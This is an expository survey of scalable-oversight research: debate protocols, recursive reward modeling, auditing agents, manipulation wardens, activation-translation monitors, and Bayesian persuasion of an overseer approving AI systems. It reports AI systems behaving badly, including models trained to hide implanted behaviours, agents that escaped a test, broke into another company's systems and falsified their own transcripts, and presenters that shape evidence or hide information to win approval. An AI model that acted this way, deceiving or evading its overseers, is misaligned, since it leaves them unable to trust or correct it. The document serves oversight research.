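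An honest opponent of an obfuscated argument can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose the judge thinks the two kinds of argument equally likely, checks one step at random and finds it correct. All the steps in the sound argument are correct, as are 1,023 of the 1,024 in the obfuscated one. A judge who reads the step accurately and reasons correctly will therefore raise the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to 50.02%.

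Knowledge of the presenters would help the judge. If the judge knew that the opponent would have found any flaw that existed, the opponent's failure to name one would be good evidence that the argument is sound. One of Barnes and Christiano's conditions for obfuscation to be a problem is that an honest debater can't convince the judge of something like this. An expert may know it from experience with many similar problems, but that experience is hard to convey in a debate. The PSPACE theorem avoided the third assumption by making the debaters all-powerful, so the assumption is needed again when their abilities are limited.

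The judge also has to assess claims more precisely. In one honest argument, the largest disagreement over any final claim was whether its probability was roughly 100% or 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, a requirement Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. In complexity terms, this narrows the class of problems they hoped debate could solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with some randomness in the checking. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics problem they were studying, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could locate the flaws.

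### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

One response, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have Alice write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it. An honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

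Their protocol also handles random steps. Alice states only the probability of each result, and Bob can dispute those probabilities. Each side then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the result. If at least one of the numbers is truly random and independent of the other, neither side can steer the result, so the judge doesn't have to allow for Alice selecting it.

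The drawback, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, is that the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by letting the debaters focus on part of an argument without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that subclaim. A human judge decides whether a claim is true only in the last round. In each round, Alice gains a reward proportional to Bob's error if she names the right direction and loses the same amount if she names the wrong one.

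Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, it is off by about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate.

This protection also excludes some honest arguments. Bob can assign slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims, and if the conclusion depends on all of them, the small doubts add up. Alice can therefore count on winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. The protocol rejects sound arguments that are not stable because nothing in the debate distinguishes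 them from obfuscated ones.

An honest Bob can win against false claims even when the argument is unstable, using computation comparable to Alice's, but only on average over many questions. His strategy also depends on hers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. Their proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs access to the true answers. Whether training would find such a strategy is still an empirical question. (The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.)

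### Checking a majority by sampling

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler protocol. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she also says which of them are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim for her to defend next.

In the main example, Alice claims that most published papers on a question support some conclusion. Suppose there are 99 papers and she lists 66 of them, two thirds, as correct and supportive. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support the conclusion, so at least 17 of her 66 listings are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking a false one. The chance is at least 1/4 for any number of papers if Alice lists two thirds of them. When the majority claim is false,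 at most half the papers support the conclusion, so at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2) are wrongly listed, which is a quarter of those she listed.

If Alice lists only 50 of the 99, a single false listing overturns the majority. Bob has a 1/50 chance of finding it with one random check, and he can't be sure of finding it without checking all 50. Because he has no faster way to find it, the rules let him object that the argument is too sensitive.

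Li, Xun and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which turns out to be the same as the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more and solves

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in S}t_i\ge 1$$

for every set S of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion. He then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she has misreported form one such set. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 papers listed, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 listed, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. For an argument that fails if any one of its n steps fails, ρ is n. That rules out long mathematical proofs, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs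 instead.

The subclaim that Bob picks becomes the new claim, which Alice must then break down. After d levels, a human judges one final claim, and a dishonest Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1/64, so she would lose at least one of 293 debates with at least 99% probability. If Alice breaks each claim into 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 final claims.

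The guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together but not which subclaims are false.

### Human judgment as an oracle

The protocols for limited debaters all model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The judge consults it by asking people, and the debaters by predicting what people would say. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol using such an oracle can do much better than theirs.

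In this setup, Bob and the judge work together, see Alice's entire argument and may put m questions to the oracle. The argument has d levels with a sensitivity of at least ρ at each, and its final claims are all different. However Bob and the judge choose their questions, there is a set of final claims that would change the conclusion if reversed, and the probability that they ask about any claim in that set is at most m/ρᵈ. Two worlds can therefore differ only in the answers to those claims, with the conclusion true in one and false in the other. Bob and the judge can't tell the worlds apart unless they ask about one of those claims. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds, they need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, they need at least 52.

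Li, Xun and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the oracle model. Classical proof systems do better because the verifier can look inside the computation. The equivalent in debate would be reading the code that implements human judgment, which they consider implausible, though a milder relaxation might help. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opponent and let a single AI prove its answer. According to Li, Xun and colleagues, this works if the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers have a special algebraic structure.

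Another weakness of the oracle model is that human judgment defines the correct answer. In an example from the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning. She excludes one study, claiming a 75% probability that a rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree about the flaw is close enough to 75%. Random disagreement among raters does no harm, but if most of them make the same mistake, that mistake counts as the correct answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list an oracle that answers some questions wrongly as an open problem. The constants in their proof are also far too large to be practical. Even for the least sensitive computations, their formula requires about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one disputed step.

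Human error could also seriously undermine the sampling protocol. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, at random. An honest Alice would then have a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates, so one loss would no longer prove that she was lying. Given enough debates, counting losses would still distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one, because the dishonest one would lose at least 2.5% of them.

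Systematic errors are harder to deal with, because a dishonest Bob can steer the debate to a final claim that people reliably get wrong. One such claim among 970,000 could be enough. The judge then faces a selected question rather than selected evidence, and Bob's opponent can no longer correct the judge's mistake.

Even a perfect oracle protects only the verdict, not the choice of evidence used to reach it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many sets of true statements can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for some other purpose. They analyse the 2023 protocol for random steps, in which the judge accepts Alice's stated probabilities if they are off by less than a small tolerance. Alice can convey information about something other than the debate's question by shifting her figures slightly up or down. The amount of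 information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing who wins. They measure the information in the transcript, whether or not a judge would notice it or be swayed by it. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent look for deviations that persist over many rounds, which makes more work for the judge.

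## Recursive reward modeling and AI-assisted auditing: evaluators who rely on AI helpers

Recursive reward modeling gives the judge AI assistants, whereas debate gives the judge a second AI that opposes the presenter. Leike and colleagues describe a procedure in which the user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task narrow enough to evaluate unaided. At each later step k, a new agent, Aₖ, attempts a harder task, and the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the user evaluate the result. The user's feedback then trains Aₖ through a reward model, as in RLHF. The help may include summaries, background information, an interpretation of Aₖ's internal workings, or the answer to a smaller question.

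One example of recursive reward modeling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the user can train the helpers by ordinary reward modeling. The user then rates a novel largely from the helpers' reports. As k grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation, and more of what the user knows about Aₖ's work comes from other AI systems, so the helpers are also presenters of evidence.

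### What the user has to assume

The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Otherwise, helping to evaluate Aₖ's work would be no simpler than doing it, and the chain could not grow. Leike and colleagues draw support from complexity theory, where it is quick to check that a route visits every point in a network exactly once, but finding such a route can take far longer. They concede that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

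This is the assumption of accurate reading, and it covers only what the user sees. Explanations don't remove the difficulty, because the agent chooses what to include in them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training changed how the model argued for those answers.

Leike and colleagues also require the user to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything. Aₖ may optimise any aspect of the work that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. With complete coverage, the user would not need to allow for selection and could take the helpers' reports at face value. Leike and colleagues suggest checking coverage by having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits.

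The helpers must also be aligned well enough for the user to leave the details to them. Leike and colleagues expect users to do this once they trust the helpers to be competent. To trust a helper that presents evidence, the user has to know what it looks for and what it tends to leave out. Leike and colleagues' argument for the whole hierarchy resembles a proof by induction. If reward modeling produces aligned agents, and if errors stay bounded from one step to the next, then each level can safely help to train the one above. Leike and colleagues call the second condition an important open question. A user who wants to settle it needs to know about every helper in the chain, including whether they all overlook the same things.

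### Losses along a chain of summaries

Suppose the test log of a faulty program records three serious failures, any one of which would make the user reject the program. One helper writes a report on the log, and a second helper summarises the report. The user reads only the summary and assumes that neither helper left out a failure. Each helper has an 80% chance of passing on any failure it reads about. On average, the report includes 2.4 of the three failures and the summary includes 1.92.

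The user approves the program only if they hear of no failures, and the chance of that depends heavily on whether the omissions are correlated. The last column adds a critic, a third helper that reads the full log and again has an 80% chance of reporting each failure, this time directly to the user.

| How the helpers omit failures | No failure reported after one summary | After two summaries | After two summaries and a critic |
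|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure separately | 0.8% | 4.7% | 0.04% |
| Each helper omits all three or none, independently of the others | 20% | 36% | 7.2% |
| All helpers omit all three in the same cases | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The second row would apply if all three failures were of one kind and a helper sometimes dismissed that kind as harmless. In the third row, the helpers share a blind spot. The chain then loses less information, because the second helper passes on whatever the first did, but the critic becomes useless.

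The third row matters because Leike and colleagues suggest that the agents in the hierarchy could share parameters or even be copies of one agent. Something similar already happens outside recursive reward modeling. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers run internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own models.

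A user who treats the summary as complete becomes certain that the program is sound. Suppose instead that the user knows the 80% figure, started at even odds and knows that helpers never invent failures. After two summaries without a failure, the probability that the program is sound is 96% in the first row, 74% in the second and 83% in the third. Knowing how much each helper omits on average therefore isn't enough. (The section on verifiable disclosure deals with what else a judge can infer from silence.)

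Summaries can also distort proportions. For example, one helper might write a report from a log of 900 passes and 100 failures, and a second helper might summarize that report. If each helper keeps failures half as often as passes, the share of failures falls from 10% in the log to about 5.3% in the report and 2.7% in the summary. The user can recover the original share by doubling the odds of failure twice, once for each helper. A user who corrects only for the helper that wrote the summary will estimate about 5.3%.

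Training can make these losses worse, as it did in the installation example, because it favours failures the helpers tend to miss. Leike and colleagues note that agents learn to exploit a reward model that stays frozen during training. They recommend continuing to collect feedback so the user can spot and correct such exploits, but fresh feedback won't help if the exploits don't show up in the summary. They also suggest using several agents together and training some to look for mistakes. Judging by the table, this works best if the agents miss different mistakes.

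### Critics and auditing agents

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write criticisms of summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead. The researchers also compared how well the models recognised flaws with how well they described them, and the results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their criticisms. If a criticism omits a flaw, someone who reads only the criticism can't tell whether the model failed to detect it or detected it without mentioning it.

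Unlike critics, auditing agents also decide what to test. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Another agent builds evaluations, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to. Finding out why a model misbehaves was harder. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that an investigator agent identified the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour 10–13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of several investigations raised this to 42%. The gain suggests that repeated runs of one agent don't all miss the same evidence, so even copies of a model may be less correlated than in the table's third row.

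In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

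Success averaged 22.2% across tools on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The scoring was generous, since a successful report could still contain nine wrong guesses. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model well behind the current best, so stronger investigators may do better.

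The agent often failed even when it had the evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a basic text-completion tool, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. One model's hidden behaviour was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but it misread the behaviour as sycophancy.

Those summaries came from Petri, another auditing tool, in an arrangement much like the chain above. Petri held conversations with each model from 106 starting instructions, and the researchers kept the 50 transcripts that it scored as most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could read the summaries or open the full transcripts. The investigator's overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect varied greatly by behaviour. It identified models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and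 models that withheld information to protect animals in 37 of 64, down from 60.

Runs that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as runs without them. Half of the runs with summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Petri's default instructions focus mainly on high-stakes sabotage, and the investigator did not account for this enough. The evidence an earlier helper selects can therefore affect both what a later helper concludes and where it looks.

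Auditing agents have done better when working with people. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, a human auditor caught the saboteur models that the agent's report had missed, and together the two flagged neither of the benign models. But unlike the AuditBench models, those saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

### A helper that warns the user

A helper can also watch a conversation and warn the user about manipulation as it happens. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people in *LLM Wardens*. Each participant talked to an AI before each of four decisions: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent access, which business strategy to recommend and which fund to invest in. In two randomly chosen conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant to a fund with a high broker fee. In half of the conditions, a second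 AI, the warden, read the conversation and could send the participant private advice. It could not block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning.

Adding a warden cut the adversarial AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but only 19 in hiring, where it was not statistically significant. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the adversary, Gemini 3 Flash.

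The warden's main drawback was unnecessary suspicion. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warden than without it. In hiring, the warden too often treated discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. If following a manipulative AI and rejecting a helpful one are equally harmful, these averages imply that the warden is worthwhile only when at least a fifth of conversations are adversarial. If following a manipulative AI is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. Not every lost "success" was harmful, since participants who refused the coding agent access to a folder usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading particular files.

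Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI systems played the users, across 14 scenarios and seven model families. Adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user. A warden as capable as the adversary lowered the rate only slightly more, to 10.8%. Instructing the simulated user to be sceptical also worked well, though several wardens did better. None of the individual models predicted human decisions well, so the comparison between weak and strong wardens may not carry over to people.

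Of the three assumptions, a warden mainly helps with the user's knowledge of the presenter, by warning that the AI may have a goal of its own. The experiment is less informative about withheld evidence, because participants began each scenario by reading information about the decision, such as the two candidates' profiles, and could compare the AI's arguments with it. If only the adversary had the relevant facts, a warden that saw only the conversation might still flag it as suspicious, but it couldn't supply the missing facts.

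### Evidence the model supplies and evidence the auditor draws

An audited model supplies some of the evidence about itself: its answers, reports and explanations. The auditor draws other evidence by deciding which logs, samples or internal activity to examine. The difference matters for allowance for selection. If an auditor picks transcripts at random, even a selection-naive judge calculates correctly. (The section on oversight rules returns to random checks.)

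The evidence a model supplies can be very useful when the model has no reason to withhold any. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for harmful requests immediately after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, including 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. But these reports cover users' behavior. A model has more reason to withhold evidence of its own faults, so the 78% figure doesn't show how many of those it would disclose.

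Some auditing techniques get a model to produce evidence in a setting where it hasn't learned to hide anything. One AuditBench tool makes the audited model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, and an investigator limited to ordinary chat rarely noticed this. With the tool, these models wrote user messages that mentioned working at Anthropic. That prompted the investigator to compare how the models treated staff of different labs, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

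Logs are harder to classify, because an auditor may choose which ones to read while the AI writes what is in them. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mainly using about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR found the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and had researched how to alter or delete them. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. All the changes METR found were small, but it couldn't rule out having missed better ones. Random sampling would not have solved this problem, because a randomly chosen transcript may still contain false entries, so an auditor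 needs logs that the agent cannot edit.

A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. OpenAI reports, in a passage Henry quotes, that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time. The first claim that monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test is that monitors cover every internal deployment.

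### Turning internal activity into text

Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. An auditor can examine activations without depending on what the model includes in its output.

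Activations are unreadable without translation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two more copies of the model. One turns an activation into a text explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a text must contain much of an activation's information if the activation can be recovered from it.

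The explanations have revealed things that models left out of their written reasoning. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, they indicated 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that nobody can check such readings against what the model believes, so they made test scenarios more realistic and confirmed that signs of suspicion became less frequent. In an auditing exercise with a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, agents that had the explanations found its hidden motive 12–15% of the time without access to its training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

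The translator is also an AI helper, and its explanations can be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's own measurements on Claude Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details. It also tests the method on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. One translator began its training on Claude's best guesses about what the model was representing, and another began on deliberately false ones. By the end, the model's activations could be reconstructed almost as accurately from the second translator's explanations as from the first's (68% of the variation, against 70%), even though 99.3% of the second's statements were implausible. This may be because both translators usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which earlier work had found to be the part of the explanation that matters most for reconstruction.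 The results may not hold for larger models, but they show that successful reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation.

Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by independent methods. The explanations also take too much compute to produce for every word of a long transcript, so an auditor must choose which activations to translate. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

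## Bayesian persuasion: steering an overseer who reasons perfectly

A presenter can still steer an overseer's decisions by choosing what the overseer gets to learn, even when all three assumptions about the judge hold: the overseer reads every item correctly, allows for selection and knows exactly how the presenter decides what to show. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far such steering can go.

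In the Bayesian persuasion model, a sender and a receiver start with the same beliefs about some unknown fact. The sender chooses a rule that sets how likely each message is in each possible case. The receiver sees both the rule and the message, updates by Bayes' rule and takes whatever action then looks best. The sender can't distort or conceal the message once it exists, a condition economists call commitment.

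Their main example is a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant, guilty or not. The judge starts out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the results in full.

The same numbers apply to approving an AI system. Suppose 30% of new systems are safe, and the overseer approves a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. That threshold makes sense if approving an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one are equally bad. An AI presenter chooses the safety test, must report the result, and gains from approval whether or not the system is safe.

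With no test, the overseer rejects everything. A perfect test gets 30% of systems approved. The presenter does best with a test that every safe system and 3/7 of unsafe systems pass. Out of 100 systems, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones then pass, so the overseer is exactly 50% sure that a passing system is safe and approves it.

| Test | Systems approved | Share of unsafe systems approved | Overseer is right |
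|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| The presenter's best | 60% | 43% | 70% |

The overseer approves 60% of systems despite knowing that 70% are unsafe and that the presenter designed the test to win approvals. Perfect reasoning keeps the test from harming the overseer, but the test doesn't help either, since the overseer is right 70% of the time with or without it. Out of every 100 systems, the overseer wrongly approves 30 unsafe ones with the test, instead of wrongly rejecting 30 safe ones without it.

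A more cautious overseer faces the same problem. If approving an unsafe system is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the threshold for approval rises to 90%, and the presenter's best test passes only one in 21 unsafe systems. Only about 3.3 of every 100 systems are then unsafe ones that get through, but each does nine times the harm of a wrongful rejection, so together they do as much harm as rejecting all 30 safe ones. The overseer could do better by committing first, like the receiver in *Information Bargaining* (2025) who ignores the sender unless the sender's rule gives the receiver at least an equal payoff.

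### The only limit on the presenter

Bayes' rule requires the overseer's possible beliefs after the test, weighted by their probabilities, to average out to the belief before it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility. They prove that it is the only limit on the presenter: for any set of beliefs with the right average, some test produces it. In the example, the overseer ends up at 0% with probability 0.4 and at 50% with probability 0.6, which averages to the original 30%.

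The presenter's problem is therefore to choose the best set of beliefs:

$$V(\mu_0)=\max_{\tau}\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\hat v(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\mu=\mu_0$$

Here μ₀ is the overseer's initial probability that the system is safe, τ(μ) is how often the test moves that probability to μ, and v̂(μ) is the presenter's payoff when it does. The payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from 50% upwards. If a test can lead to two beliefs, its average payoff lies on the straight line between those two points on the graph of v̂. The best achievable payoff is therefore the height, at μ₀, of the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that lies on or above the graph. This curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at a belief of 50%, so its height at 30% is 0.6. Economists call drawing such a curve concavification.

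The presenter benefits from the sharp threshold. A failed test does it no harm, because the overseer would have rejected the system anyway, while a pass changes the decision. The presenter also makes the overseer no more confident than approval requires. In the example, the overseer is certain whenever it rejects and exactly undecided between approving and rejecting whenever it approves. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that optimal signals have similar properties under fairly general conditions.

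Without a threshold, the result changes. If the presenter's payoff were the overseer's probability that the system is safe, the presenter would earn 0.3 on average with any test and gain nothing from persuasion. If the payoff were the square of that probability, the presenter would earn 0.09 with no test, 0.15 on average with the test above and 0.3 with a perfect one. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is optimal whenever the payoff curve bends upwards like this. So in theory, an overseer who controls the presenter's reward can make full disclosure the presenter's best choice, provided the overseer knows which test the presenter used.

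### Whether training commits a model to a rule

Committing to report test results truthfully helps the presenter. If the presenter could report a pass after a failed test, the overseer would expect this and ignore the report, and approvals would fall from 60% to zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic where law or procedure enforces it. For example, US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone.

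Kamenica and Lin calculate that when there are two possible actions, commitment has no value to a sender in at least a quarter of the possible combinations of the two sides' preferences. With three actions, that lower bound drops to one in 27.

Training gives a model something like commitment. A model's weights stay fixed across millions of conversations, so its tendencies are the same in all of them. Reinforcement learning also rewards a policy for its average success over many cases, and a committed sender would compare rules in the same way.

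However, the sender in the theory accounts for how the receiver's trust depends on the rule, and training usually leaves this out. The raters' beliefs, or the reward model that imitates them, stay roughly fixed while the policy changes. Suppose the overseer approves every system that passes, believing that only 3/7 of unsafe systems do. A presenter that switches to a test every system passes then gets 100% approval, and the overseer is right only 30% of the time. If the overseer learns of the switch, a pass no longer tells it anything about safety, and approvals fall to zero. A committed sender would foresee this loss of trust and stop at 3/7. Training against a fixed evaluator doesn't penalize going further, as in the earlier installation example, where the evaluator's suspicion stayed at 50% while the AI learned to hide every error.

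### What the overseer knows and what the model wants

Someone overseeing a real AI system rarely knows its selection rule. Nobody can read a rule such as "3/7 of unsafe systems pass" from the system's weights. The overseer could estimate the rule from cases where the truth later came out, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks where such cases are scarce.

The 60% is an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve only if the receiver's beliefs about the sender are correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, under this condition, no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than their model does. A presenter can do much better against an overseer with mistaken beliefs about the presenter, as in the switch to a test that everything passes.

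The theory also assumes that the overseer reads accurately. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption by adding framing, which is wording that carries no information about the particular case but changes the overseer's initial belief. Suppose reassuring language raises the overseer's initial belief that a system is safe from 30% to 40%, while the true share of safe systems stays at 30%. The presenter can then use a test that two thirds of unsafe systems pass, and the overseer will still approve every system that passes. Approvals rise to 77%, and the overseer is right only 53% of the time, which is worse than if it had ignored the presenter, so a small misreading removes the protection that perfect reasoning gave.

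Dütting and colleagues also find that choosing the best wording for a fixed disclosure rule is computationally hard, and that small errors in predicting how readers will react can change the result abruptly. Choosing the wording and the rule together is easier and less sensitive to such errors.

The example assumes that the presenter wants approval regardless of the facts. This describes the reward in RLHF well, because that reward depends on how good the work looks to evaluators. Rewards from automatic tests or later outcomes are different, because they depend partly on the facts. The model's own goals may also differ from its reward, and a model that cared about safety might want the overseer to know the truth. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the sender's preferences closer to the receiver's can reduce how much the sender reveals.

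### Hidden tests

A presenter might run the test it promised and report the result honestly, but also run other tests in private and show only the favorable results. Dai and colleagues study this case. Their sender commits to a first experiment whose result both sides see. It can then run more experiments, up to a limit only it knows, and choose which results to disclose, but it can't falsify any of them.

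In their main example, the receiver has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. If the receiver is overseeing an AI system, these could be rejection, limited release and full release. The overseer chooses limited release if the system is at least 1/3 likely to be safe, and full release if it is at least 2/3 likely.

Suppose 20% of systems are safe. If the presenter could commit to running no other tests, its best choice would be a test that every safe system and half of the unsafe ones pass. Out of 100 systems, 20 safe and 40 unsafe ones pass. The overseer then believes a passing system has a 1/3 chance of being safe and grants it limited release, so the presenter earns 1.2 on average.

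Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the presenter can run one more test in private. After a pass, it could run a conclusive test, show the result if the system is safe and say nothing otherwise. If the overseer didn't suspect this, a presenter able to run the test would earn 1.4, because proof of safety would turn limited release into full release, while silence would leave the limited release in place.

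But an overseer who does suspect it will be warier of a pass that comes without proof. On average, ten of the 20 safe systems now come with proof. The other ten look the same as the 40 unsafe systems that passed, so a system that passes without proof has only a 20% chance of being safe, and the overseer rejects it. Dai and colleagues prove that the presenter can't earn the full 1.2 in any equilibrium of this game.

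The presenter could instead choose a stricter first test that every safe system passes but only one in eight unsafe systems do. A pass then makes the overseer 2/3 sure that the system is safe, which is enough for full release, so the presenter gains nothing from further tests and earns 0.9. The overseer also benefits. At 1/3, it was indifferent between limited release and rejection, so the original test did not help it, but at 2/3 release is clearly better than rejection. The overseer's doubts about hidden tests can therefore lead the presenter to provide better evidence.

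Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sender would gain by proving one of the possibilities that the belief leaves open. In the example, a belief of 1/3 is non-credible and a belief of 2/3 is credible. In settings like this one, if the sender's best experiment can lead to a non-credible belief, enough uncertainty about the number of hidden experiments keeps the sender's payoff below its commitment payoff.

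If the overseer knows exactly how many more tests the presenter can run, the problem disappears, because the presenter can run that many uninformative tests and show every result to prove that it has hidden nothing. If the overseer is nearly certain of the number, the presenter can get close to its commitment payoff in at least one equilibrium.

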